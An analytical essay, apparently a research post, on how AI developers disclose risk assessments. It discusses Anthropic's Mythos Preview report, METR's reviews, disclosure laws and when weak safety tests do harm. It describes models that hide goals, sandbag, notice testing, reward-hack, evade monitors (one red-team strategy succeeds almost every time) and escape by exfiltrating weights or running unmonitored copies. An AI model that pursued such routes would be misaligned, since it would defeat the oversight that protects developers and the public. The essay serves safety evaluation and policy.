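- poisoning the training data of later models
- copying a model to an outside server and running it there
- setting up an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's own computers

For any of these to cause harm, the model has to attempt it and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic therefore assesses separately how likely the model is to try and how likely its monitoring and security are to stop it. In simplified form:

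risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

For each pathway, Anthropic lists the factors that limit the risk and rates them in words rather than numbers. Of the 21 ratings, 11 are "moderate", 10 are "weak" and none is "strong".

Several weak barriers can together make a good one if they fail independently. But all six pathways share one barrier, which is that the model probably has no inclination to try. If Anthropic misjudged the model's inclinations, all six arguments would weaken at once, and Anthropic would have to rely much more on monitoring, which it rates as weak for four of the six. The report also doesn't define "very low" or give a rule for combining the ratings, so readers can follow the argument but cannot check its last step.

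### The assumptions that carry the weight

Anthropic's judgement about Mythos Preview's inclinations depends on the assumption that the model could not have hidden dangerous goals during testing. The main evidence for this assumption is that the model is bad at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests models on covert side tasks, earlier models that reasoned at length almost never avoided detection by the monitor, and Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests don't closely match the sabotage it is worried about, and that they may be unrealistically hard because the secret is in the model's instructions. Anthropic also did not train the model specifically to do well on these tests, so it cannot rule out that the model underperformed on purpose.

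A training error makes this assumption weaker. Developers try not to reward a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because it might learn to leave out anything incriminating. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical fault gave the reward software access to the reasoning. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning. The same fault affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6.

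Anthropic also has to assume that the model behaves in tests much as it does in real use. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Anthropic mainly responds that it also studied the model's real work for employees, and it regards data from real use as immune to this problem. This is good evidence, and the most worrying behaviour in early use did come from real work. But Anthropic can collect such evidence only after it has put the model to use, and it admitted that when it first gave the model to employees, it did not know how risky the model was.

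In one trial of a known danger, Anthropic trained a model to start putting bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's audit missed this behaviour, but its monitors detected it. Its audits had succeeded in earlier exercises of this kind, including the trial with the three saboteurs.

The monitors depend on a different assumption, that the model does not know their weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the offline monitor. The results varied enormously with the kind of attack:

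| Test of the offline monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Covert side tasks in SHADE-Arena, with reasoning | 97% |
| Difficult cases with a long harmless transcript before and after | 32% |
| The METR employee's best strategy | About 0% |

Anthropic points out that the third test is harsher than real use, where the monitor reads a long transcript many times. It accepts the last result and says that it relies significantly on "security by obscurity". When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the system's main weaknesses, the model did not name them. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that could identify them would have a reason to withhold them.

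Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. Its calculation does not quite support this. If the model has many opportunities and attacks at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely, there is a 37% chance of no attack, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. Anthropic correctly says that "none or several" is more likely than "exactly one". But the argument concerns a model that attacks at least once, and in that case the chance of only one attack is 58% (0.368 / 0.632). At lower rates of attack, it is even higher. This does not overturn the conclusion, because a good monitor may catch a single attack, but readers can find the problem only because Anthropic published the calculation.

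Anthropic had not measured the reliability of other parts. It had not quantified how well its checks of training environments worked. It regularly changed the filters in the monitor's second stage without measuring how many harmful cases the new filters missed. It had never tested whether its incident investigations would expose a misaligned model.

### The correction of 10 April

The correction concerned a separate monitoring system, which reads what the model does during training. Anthropic originally wrote that "we ran it" on a diverse set of reward hacks and on data known to make models misbehave more widely, to test the system's recall. In the corrected version, Anthropic says it ran "a key component of it", drops the word "diverse" and explains that the data came from earlier papers. The results stayed the same. The component reliably detected all of the data from the papers and caught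 about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to count as a severe problem.

On 7 April a reader could reasonably have concluded that the whole system catches about 90% of such reward hacks, but from 10 April the reader knew only that one component does. The whole system could catch more or fewer, depending on how its components are combined. If every alarm must go through a later stage that forwards 80% of them, the system catches 72% (0.9 × 0.8). If a second component can raise its own alarms and catches half of what the first one misses, the system catches 95%. Anthropic does not say which arrangement is closer to the actual system.

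Anthropic kept its conclusion that the monitoring gives it "strong (though not perfect)" visibility into reward hacking in training. The conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic stated it with the same confidence as before, even though the evidence for it was now weaker. The conclusion matters to the larger argument because training monitoring is part of the first and most important reason Anthropic gives for trusting its training process.

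In the same revision, Anthropic clarified that some statements about the future concern only failures similar to those it found in Mythos Preview, not every alignment risk that later models might pose.

Anthropic does not say who noticed the problem or why the first wording was wrong. It mentions no deadline for the risk report, so the idea that it was rushed is at most an inference, although two months earlier Anthropic had disclosed time pressure in testing Opus 4.6. It listed the changes at the front of the document, but anyone who read only the first version would still have the wrong impression.

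### METR's reviews

METR had already begun reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot in 2025, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review and sample data from earlier alignment tests. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in February 2026, it received five passages withheld from the public, another internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It began this review on 11 February and published its findings a month later.

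In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it was much less satisfied with the supporting argument. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and that Anthropic had not studied what difference this made. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do by itself.

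In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments on Opus 4.6 had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at covert sabotage than the published scores suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

Anthropic revised the sabotage report by 3 March, and METR removed two significant and six minor criticisms in response. The two significant ones were that Anthropic had mostly considered misalignment from reinforcement learning, neglecting earlier stages of training, and that it had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Anthropic could address both by explaining its reasoning better. Most of the remaining criticisms, such as the lack of a study of whether the model recognised when it was being tested, called for new experiments,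 which Anthropic could hardly have completed in the six days after it received METR's draft.

METR's second review, of Anthropic's argument about automated research, was harsher. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of very low risk if it had needed to rely on the original evidence alone. That evidence was mainly a survey in which reportedly none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR learned that one of the five employees Anthropic had questioned again never directly answered the question, so the accurate figure was none of 15.

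METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also describes the questionnaire. The questionnaire's title named the threshold the company hoped to rule out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option well below the 50% cut-off, such as "less than 1%". It added that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing every researcher, a possibility Anthropic's argument missed. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, but the survey was already finished, so better wording could not fix its results.

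METR agreed with the conclusions of both reports partly because customers had by then used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. This is sensible evidence about the model, but Anthropic did not have it at launch, so METR's agreement does not show that Anthropic's case was good enough for the decision it was meant to support.

The reviews also had limits, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR says that it rephrased one minor point in the first review to protect confidential information and that the second had no redactions. It wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

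### What useful disclosure contains

Barnett and Thiergart argued in an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of a safety case. Some of these assumptions concern the present model, such as that the testers have thought of every important threat and that the test tasks resemble real ones. Others concern the next model. For example, developers often assume that milder abilities, which serve as a warning, will appear well before dangerous ones. If the two appear together, or the gap between them is shorter than the time between evaluations, a clean result gives no warning of the dangerous abilities.

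Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify their assumptions as well as declare them, because they want regulators to halt development if a developer cannot justify them adequately. They think many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, and few developers would accept such a rule.

STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, is more practical. It lists what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological abilities: how the test relates to a threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed and compared with people, and how they interpret the result. Readers can use these details to judge how much evidence a failed test provides. STREAM does not cover monitors, so a developer would need to adapt it for a claim like the one Anthropic corrected.

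A disclosure that helps a reader judge such a claim has seven parts. The table applies them to the corrected passage on training monitoring.

| What a reader needs | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| The assumption | Monitoring gives a good view of bad behaviour during training |
| Whether anyone tested it | Yes, for one key component |
| On which model | Mythos Preview rewrote some of the transcripts to make them harder to detect; Anthropic does not name the model behind the others |
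| Who tested it | Anthropic |
| The result | About 90% of reward hacks caught, with no total given; when Mythos Preview could revise its rewrites repeatedly, about 40% of the hacks tested fell below the alarm threshold |
| The writer's confidence | "Strong (though not perfect)" |
| What would change the conclusion | Nothing specific to this claim |

This disclosure is detailed by the usual standards of the field, but the last row of the table is nearly empty. Although Anthropic says elsewhere that many findings could make its assessment inapplicable to a later model, it names no detection rate below which it would stop trusting the monitor. It is therefore hard to tell whether a worse result would have changed anything.

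An invented example shows how the seven parts fit into ordinary prose. Suppose a developer writes: "We have tested our monitoring extensively and are confident that it would detect a model that tried to switch off its logs." A more useful version might read:

> We assume that our monitor would flag a model that tried to switch off its logs. Two engineers who had not built the monitor tested its first stage on 60 transcripts in which we had told Model A to do this. The first stage flagged 54, which suggests a recall between about 80% and 95% on such transcripts. We have not tested the second stage, and we have not tested either stage on transcripts from Model B, which we plan to release next week. We are moderately confident that the monitor would catch most attempts by Model B. We will withdraw this claim if the monitor misses five or more of the first 20 test transcripts from Model B.

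Both versions are made up. The second is several times as long, but the engineers who ran such a test would already know most of what it contains. Writing it down would make it hard to overlook that nobody has tested the monitor on the model about to be released.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. Developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, the kind of risk that mattered most for Mythos Preview, but the public does not see those. The law does not specifically require a list of untested assumptions, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic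 risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly described a test of one component as a test of the whole system could therefore be breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach to frameworks and transparency, and it doesn't add a general duty to disclose assumptions either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. In the report, the developer must justify why the risk is acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model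 and build it into other systems, and describe how it elicited the model's abilities. These requirements cover much of the table above, including the last row. The public may get only a summary, though, and summaries tend to omit caveats.

### Caveats that readers ignore, hide behind or exploit

Most people who hear about a risk report will learn only that the risk is "very low". Caveats can also be lost between one company's own documents. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 described the five employees who had first answered its survey differently, but the later risk report stated only that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. The earlier caveat was still useful because METR's reviewers compared the two documents and asked what had happened. A disclosure can work if a few people read it closely and can get answers. It works better if the most important caveat appears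 beside the conclusion. The introduction to the Mythos Preview report did mention errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

Caveats can also protect the company that writes them, because it can later say that it warned everybody. Admitting a weakness is easy if the release goes ahead regardless. Anthropic wrote in April that its errors reflected a standard of rigour that would not be good enough for more capable models. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the company's next major disclosure, from August, which reported unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and more exposure of models' reasoning to grading. Some of these lapses may date from before April, so they do not prove that Anthropic ignored its own warning. But an admission constrains a developer only if the developer says in advance what it will do if the weakness persists,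 such as delaying the next model or restricting access to it.

The worry about attackers is stronger for monitors than for most other safeguards, because the effectiveness of Anthropic's monitoring depends partly on keeping its weaknesses secret. A published description of them could end up in the training data of the models being monitored. Anthropic therefore disclosed that one strategy got past the monitor almost every time, but withheld the strategy. Attackers still learn that such a strategy exists, but a capable attacker would probably have assumed so already, and readers learn something they could not have guessed from the other scores.

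When a developer redacts a risk report, readers have to trust its choice of what to withhold unless an outsider can see the full text. METR checked all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and found that disclosing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It thought the company could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

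## When a weak check is worse than an acknowledged gap

A developer that realises just before a launch that one of its tests is weak can run it anyway, or skip it and say openly that the question is unanswered. Running the test can leave people worse off if the developer becomes less cautious after a pass, even though the test catches some dangerous models. A worked example shows how much less cautious the developer would have to become.

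### What a pass is worth

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer believes its hastily built test catches 90% of dangerous models, but it catches only 30%. The test raises no false alarms, and the developer withholds any model it flags.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is dangerous once it has passed:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(dangerous) × P(pass | dangerous) / P(pass)

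Here P(pass | dangerous) is the chance that a dangerous model passes. A pass can come from a dangerous model that the test misses or from a harmless one, so:

P(pass) = P(dangerous) × P(pass | dangerous) + P(harmless) × P(pass | harmless)

The developer thinks a dangerous model passes 10% of the time, so it calculates the chance of a pass as 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.91, and the risk after a pass as 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%. But a dangerous model actually passes 70% of the time, so the chance of a pass is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.97, and the true risk after a pass is 0.07 / 0.97, or 7.2%.

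The pass is real evidence, because it lowers the risk from 10% to 7.2%. The false assurance is the difference between 7.2% and the 1.1% the developer infers. The developer is unlikely to notice the error from the results alone, because ten models in a row would pass the weak test 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰) and would pass the test the developer thinks it has 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰).

### Four policies compared

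Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model without precautions causes harm, and that precautions such as restricted access and close monitoring would prevent 80% of that harm.

| Policy | Calculation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No test and no precautions | 0.1 | 10% |
| Weak test alone | 0.1 × 0.7 | 7% |
| Precautions alone | 0.1 × 0.2 | 2% |
| Weak test and precautions | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 1.4% |

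(The weak test alone gives 7% rather than 7.2% because this figure also counts the models that the developer withholds.)

Adding the test always helps if the developer keeps the same precautions, but it can do harm if the developer drops them because the model passed. If the test caught 90% of dangerous models, using it alone would leave a 1% chance of harm, compared with 2% for the precautions alone. Replacing the precautions with the test would therefore seem reasonable to a developer that wrongly believed the test was this good, but it would raise the chance of harm from 2% to 7%.

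### The break-even condition

Let h be the chance of harm before either the test or the precautions in question. Let r be the test's true recall, and x the share of the harm that those precautions would remove. Keeping the precautions and skipping the test leaves h × (1 − x). Running the test and dropping the precautions leaves h × (1 − r). The second is larger when:

x > r

A weak test is worse than an acknowledged gap only if it displaces precautions that would have removed a larger share of the risk than the test detects. A test that catches 30% of dangerous models is worth using in place of a precaution that removes 20% of the risk, but not one that removes 80%.

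If the developer drops only some of its precautions, x is the share of the risk getting past the remaining precautions that the dropped ones would have removed. A developer with strong precautions therefore has little room to relax them. If a pass makes the developer slightly careless, so that its precautions remove 70% of the harm instead of 80%, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 2.1%, slightly more than the 2% chance with no test.

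The developer may also be unsure how it will react to a pass. If it drops every precaution with probability q, the chance of harm is 1.4% + q × 5.6%, which exceeds 2% once q is above about 11%.

A weak test can also increase risk without making anybody feel safer, if it takes time away from better precautions. A team with one week left might use it either to run the test or to improve its precautions. If that week could raise the precautions from 80% to 87% effective, the chance of harm would be 1.3% without the test, compared with 1.4% if the team ran the test and kept the original precautions.

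### What the example leaves out

In the example, danger is all or nothing and a withheld model does no harm. The Hugging Face breach, which mainly involved an unreleased model, shows how wrong the second assumption can be.

It also assumes that the precautions work equally well on the models the test catches and the ones it misses. Suppose instead that the test catches only crude misbehaviour, which the precautions would have stopped anyway. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the precautions alone would stop 80 of those. If the 30 that the test catches are all among these 80, then 20 models still cause harm with or without the test, and any relaxation of the precautions after a pass adds to that harm.

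False alarms would hold back harmless models and make a pass slightly less informative. If the weak test also flagged 10% of harmless models, it would flag 30 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones out of 1,000, so three flags in four would be wrong. The risk after a pass would be 8.0% instead of 7.2%. The chance of harm would stay at 7% if the developer still withheld every flagged model. But staff who mostly see wrong flags will probably start to overrule them, and if they overruled half at random, the chance of harm would rise to 8.5%. If the test flagged 30% of harmless models as well as 30% of dangerous ones, a pass would provide no evidence of safety, and the risk after it would still be 10%.

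### Claims of a "false sense of security"

Whether displacement happens depends on how people and organisations behave. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, spent decades collecting articles in which experts warned that a precaution would create a false sense of security. In *False Sense of Security* (2018), he observes that people usually say this about precautions they already dislike. Flu experts who discourage masks for the general public often give this warning, but Sandman says the warnings stop when hospitals make unvaccinated staff wear masks. In 2014 California repealed a rule requiring food workers to wear gloves, on the grounds that gloves made them careless.

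Sandman nevertheless thinks the problem is real, and that he dismissed it too easily a few years earlier. Any precaution people know about makes them feel safer, and a useful one also protects them. When the feeling is stronger than the protection, people neglect other precautions they still need. The reverse happens when a precaution works better than people realise. He expects the most harm where the danger is serious and every available precaution is weak, so that people ought to take several. This describes the safeguards on advanced AI models fairly well.

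One of Sandman's examples is a 2017 study of health workers who had a flu-like illness. Of those vaccinated against flu, 45% went to work anyway, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. The vaccinated workers may have assumed they only had a cold. He warns against trusting a single study, and morale and sick pay also affect who stays at home.

He also describes the opposite effect, in which taking one precaution can persuade people that they take a risk seriously and so make them more likely to take others. People who get a yearly flu shot take more of the other recommended precautions than people who don't.

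### Helmets, masks and medical tests

Researchers call the behaviour that Sandman worries about risk compensation. They have studied it most directly in everyday settings such as cycling, where they often find little of it. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists who wear helmets take more risks. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In ten studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without.

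Most of these studies cannot show whether helmets make cyclists take more risks, because careful people may be more likely to wear helmets in the first place. Only three measured the same cyclists without a helmet and then with one, and none supported risk compensation. In one of them, cyclists who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without them. Esmaeilikia and colleagues do not count this as support for risk compensation, since taking a helmet off is different from putting one on. But a developer deciding whether to abandon a weak test is also considering removing a protection, so for that decision the result is slight evidence that people may become more careful when they lose one.

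Later evidence is less one-sided. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a more recent study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they did not wear one.

Research on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic is similarly mixed. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask, but in 5 of 6 field experiments they kept the same distance or more. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used mobile phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes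 at home under mask orders and went to restaurants more. They could not tell whether the orders raised or lowered transmission overall.

A medical test is more like an AI evaluation than a helmet is, because it gives people a result that may be wrong. Millest and colleagues describe a survey at two American universities in which students who took COVID tests also went to risky events, such as large indoor gatherings, more often. Students attended more of these events the more they thought testing reduced the risk of infection. Some may have taken a test because they were going out anyway. But in a randomised trial of antibody tests, learning the result did not significantly change people's precautions.

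Cancer screening offers a direct parallel, because a test can miss a cancer and reassure the patient. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* reports interviews with people diagnosed with bowel cancer after a negative screening test. They had treated the result as an "all clear", and some remembered only on reflection that the accompanying material told them to watch for symptoms. The interviews cannot show how often such reassurance delays a diagnosis, because everyone interviewed had cancer. In *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, focus group participants thought a clear result might briefly delay a visit to the doctor, but not if symptoms persisted.

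These findings are a good reason to distrust anyone whose only argument against a safety measure is a prediction that people will become less careful. They also suggest that how reassured people feel depends on what they believe about a protection, so overselling a test could do more harm than running it.

### When a release depends on a pass

AI developers have rules that let them relax precautions after a model passes a check, so staff can drop precautions by following policy, without becoming careless. Cyclists have no rule telling them they may ride faster in a helmet, so the weak evidence that helmets and masks make people take more risks gives little reassurance about AI checks.

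The decision tree used to send the Deepwater Horizon's cement-logging team home worked in the same way, whether or not anyone felt safer. A decision-maker may also know a check only from its summary. Rae and Alexander quote the inquiry into the Australian insulation scheme, where counsel asked the minister whether it would have been right to find out how much risk remained. The minister said no, because officials had explained in the next sentence of the briefing how they proposed to manage the risks.

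An AI developer has less reason than a reckless cyclist to notice that it has relaxed too far. The cyclist is the person most likely to get hurt, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company.

Formal rules have an advantage over a cyclist's instincts because a company can rewrite them. A company can also put precautions in place before it has a result, as Anthropic did with security before its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. It is still largely unknown how often passing a test leads AI companies to skip precautions, because outsiders rarely learn what a developer would have done without the test.

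### The case for hasty measures

Shlegeris expects some developers to be badly rushed. In *Ten people on the inside*, he argues that a few worried employees at such a developer could still reduce the risk substantially with measures that need few resources. "Ten is much better than zero," he writes. He wants researchers to develop these measures now so that such a team could use them later. One reader doubted that useful measures could avoid disrupting colleagues, with a partial exception for after-the-fact monitoring of a company's internal AI use. Another suggested measures that also improve the product, such as catching jailbreaks.

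The break-even condition supports Shlegeris's argument for the kind of company he has in mind. A weak test can displace little at a developer that takes almost no precautions, so it lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 7%. False assurance does more harm at a careful developer, where it can displace strong precautions. But a weak test at a careless company can still be worse than no test if it reassures someone outside the company, such as a regulator who would otherwise have stepped in.

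Rae and Alexander are more suspicious of weak checks. They call safety activities "risk enablers as well as risk controls", because tests meant to find danger also lead people to believe that they may go ahead. In large projects, they say, even the schedule may depend on the checks finding nothing. In the insulation scheme, for example, officials briefed the minister three times in four days about the danger of electrocution from foil insulation after the first installer's death in October 2009, and recommended keeping it in the programme. It stayed for several more months. But Rae and Alexander also accept that one check that misses a hazard need not be disastrous, since an organisation often has several chances to find it. Their argument is strongest where passing one check removes the other chances.

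A developer should do more than admit what it doesn't know, because people may tolerate an admitted gap just as they tolerate a weak test. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 without a good test of the model's ability to subvert safeguards. But OpenAI did extend its monitoring when it admitted that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

In the worked example, let a be the chance that an admitted gap leads the developer to adopt the precautions, and k the chance that it keeps them after a pass. The chance of harm is 10% − 8% × a with the gap and 7% − 5.6% × k with the weak test. The gap is safer if:

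a > 0.375 + 0.7 × k

| Chance of keeping precautions after a pass | Chance of adopting them needed for the gap to be safer |
|---|---|
| 0% | Above 37.5% |
| 25% | Above 55% |
| 50% | Above 72.5% |
| 75% | Above 90% |
| 90% | Impossible |

An acknowledged gap is safer than a weak test only if it makes the developer much more careful than a pass would. If people ignore the admission, even a test that misses 70% of dangerous models is better than no test.

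### Rules for a team that is short of time

The easiest remedy is to try the check on planted failures, which are cases that someone has deliberately made dangerous. Even one is useful. Suppose a team thinks its check is equally likely to catch 90% or 30% of dangerous models. If the check misses a single planted failure, the chance that it catches only 30% rises from 50% to 87.5% (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1)). A catch is less informative, and lowers that chance to 25%.

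Ten planted failures would almost always be enough to tell the weak test from the good one. If the team requires at least seven catches, the weak test would pass about 1% of the time and the good one would fail about as often. Someone who did not build the test should choose the failures, because its builders will tend to plant the kind they designed it to catch. Even then, the trial will not cover unforeseen dangers, such as the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5.

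The developer should keep its precautions until the test has passed a trial on planted failures, and should then relax them only as far as the result supports. If the test catches ten planted failures out of ten, its recall could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/10)), which is too low to replace precautions that remove 80% of the harm. Catching fourteen out of fourteen would support a recall of at least 81%, provided that the planted failures resemble the real danger.

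If there is no time for a trial, the team can still run the test and use it only as an alarm, stopping the release if the test raises a flag and changing nothing if it passes. This is the fourth policy in the table, with a 1.4% chance of harm, and it works even if nobody knows the test's recall. It requires the company to decide beforehand that a flag will stop the release, as OpenAI did when it kept an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to launch. If no result would change the plan, the team would do better to spend its time on precautions.

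An acknowledged gap also needs a consequence. A developer that writes "We have not tested whether this model can disable its monitor" has not yet committed to doing anything about it. The developer could add that the model will not be allowed to work on the monitoring software until the test is done. People who want to give the model that work then have a reason to get it tested.

The wording that reaches decision-makers also matters. Sandman recommends presenting an imperfect precaution as "not that great but the best we've got". His colleague Jody Lanard and a group of Southeast Asian officials tried similar wording in a few informal focus groups with hotel staff in Malaysia, to encourage hand-washing against bird flu. Staff who heard that hand-washing was not all that great but the best measure available planned to wash their hands more than staff who heard enthusiastic claims. Sandman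 admits that these focus groups prove very little.

Overselling a weak check can also delay a better one. In a 2012 report for which Sandman was an adviser, Michael Osterholm and colleagues argued that exaggerated claims for the existing flu vaccine had weakened the incentive to develop a more effective one. A safety team could similarly struggle to get money to improve a test if its managers already believe the test catches 90% of dangerous models.
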